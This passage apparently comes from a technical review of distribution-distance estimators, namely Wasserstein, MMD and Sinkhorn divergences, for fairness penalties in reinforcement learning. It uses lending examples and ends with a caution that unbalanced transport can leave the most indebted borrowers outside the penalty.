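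These experiments compared actions in individual states, and each action had at most eight numbers. They provide little evidence about distributions of visited states with 88 features, where the sampling error of W1 is much larger.

Researchers who compare distributions of several quantities at once have often chosen MMD for practical reasons. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, use W1 to bound the error in a policy's gradient. For training, they switch to a version of MMD that searches for the single direction in which two distributions differ most, because they consider exact transport too slow and Wasserstein distances hard to estimate and train on. Mohammadi and colleagues also chose MMD because Wasserstein distances take a lot of computation in several dimensions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching* uses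 MMD because it gives a simpler objective for training a neural network.

Yang and colleagues used a W1 critic instead, but they chose it over divergences that require overlapping distributions, such as KL, and did not compare it with MMD. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Regularized Wasserstein Loss* (2022) used the Sinkhorn divergence, which lies between W1 and MMD. Its method matched or beat existing methods on Atari games and did particularly well when rewards had several components. None of these papers compares demographic groups, so they are better evidence about the computation each distance requires than about fairness.

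### Which estimator to use

For a single credit score, sorting is the best choice because it is fast, has nothing to tune, and gives a result in score points. The estimate still requires enough people in each group, which F-PPO's window of 300 applicants does not provide.

With a handful of meaningful features, such as income, debt and payment history, the Sinkhorn divergence is a reasonable first choice for batches of up to a few thousand people. It accepts any table of distances between states, so a designer can make crossing an approval threshold count for more than an equal change elsewhere. A critic with an ordinary gradient penalty can use only straight-line distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with the Sinkhorn divergence for online imitation, the closest case in their survey to comparing groups' visited states, though they present it as a first experiment rather than an established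 best method.

For dozens of learned features, all-pairs MMD with bandwidths around the median distance is the easiest to start with. If the batches are too large for memory, random features are a better substitute than linear-time MMD. A Wasserstein critic is worth the extra tuning when the groups are so far apart that the kernel gives almost no gradient, or when a few people in extreme states matter a great deal. Exact transport is too slow for routine use in training but is useful for checking the final result on a few features.

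Zhu and colleagues note in their survey that *unbalanced* transport, which can leave people unmatched by adding a fixed amount to the distance for each one, often copes better with small batches. Following this general advice could backfire in fairness problems, because the people left unmatched are those whose matches would add the most to the distance. In lending, these could be the borrowers deepest in debt, and once they are unmatched, their falling further into debt would no longer raise the penalty.
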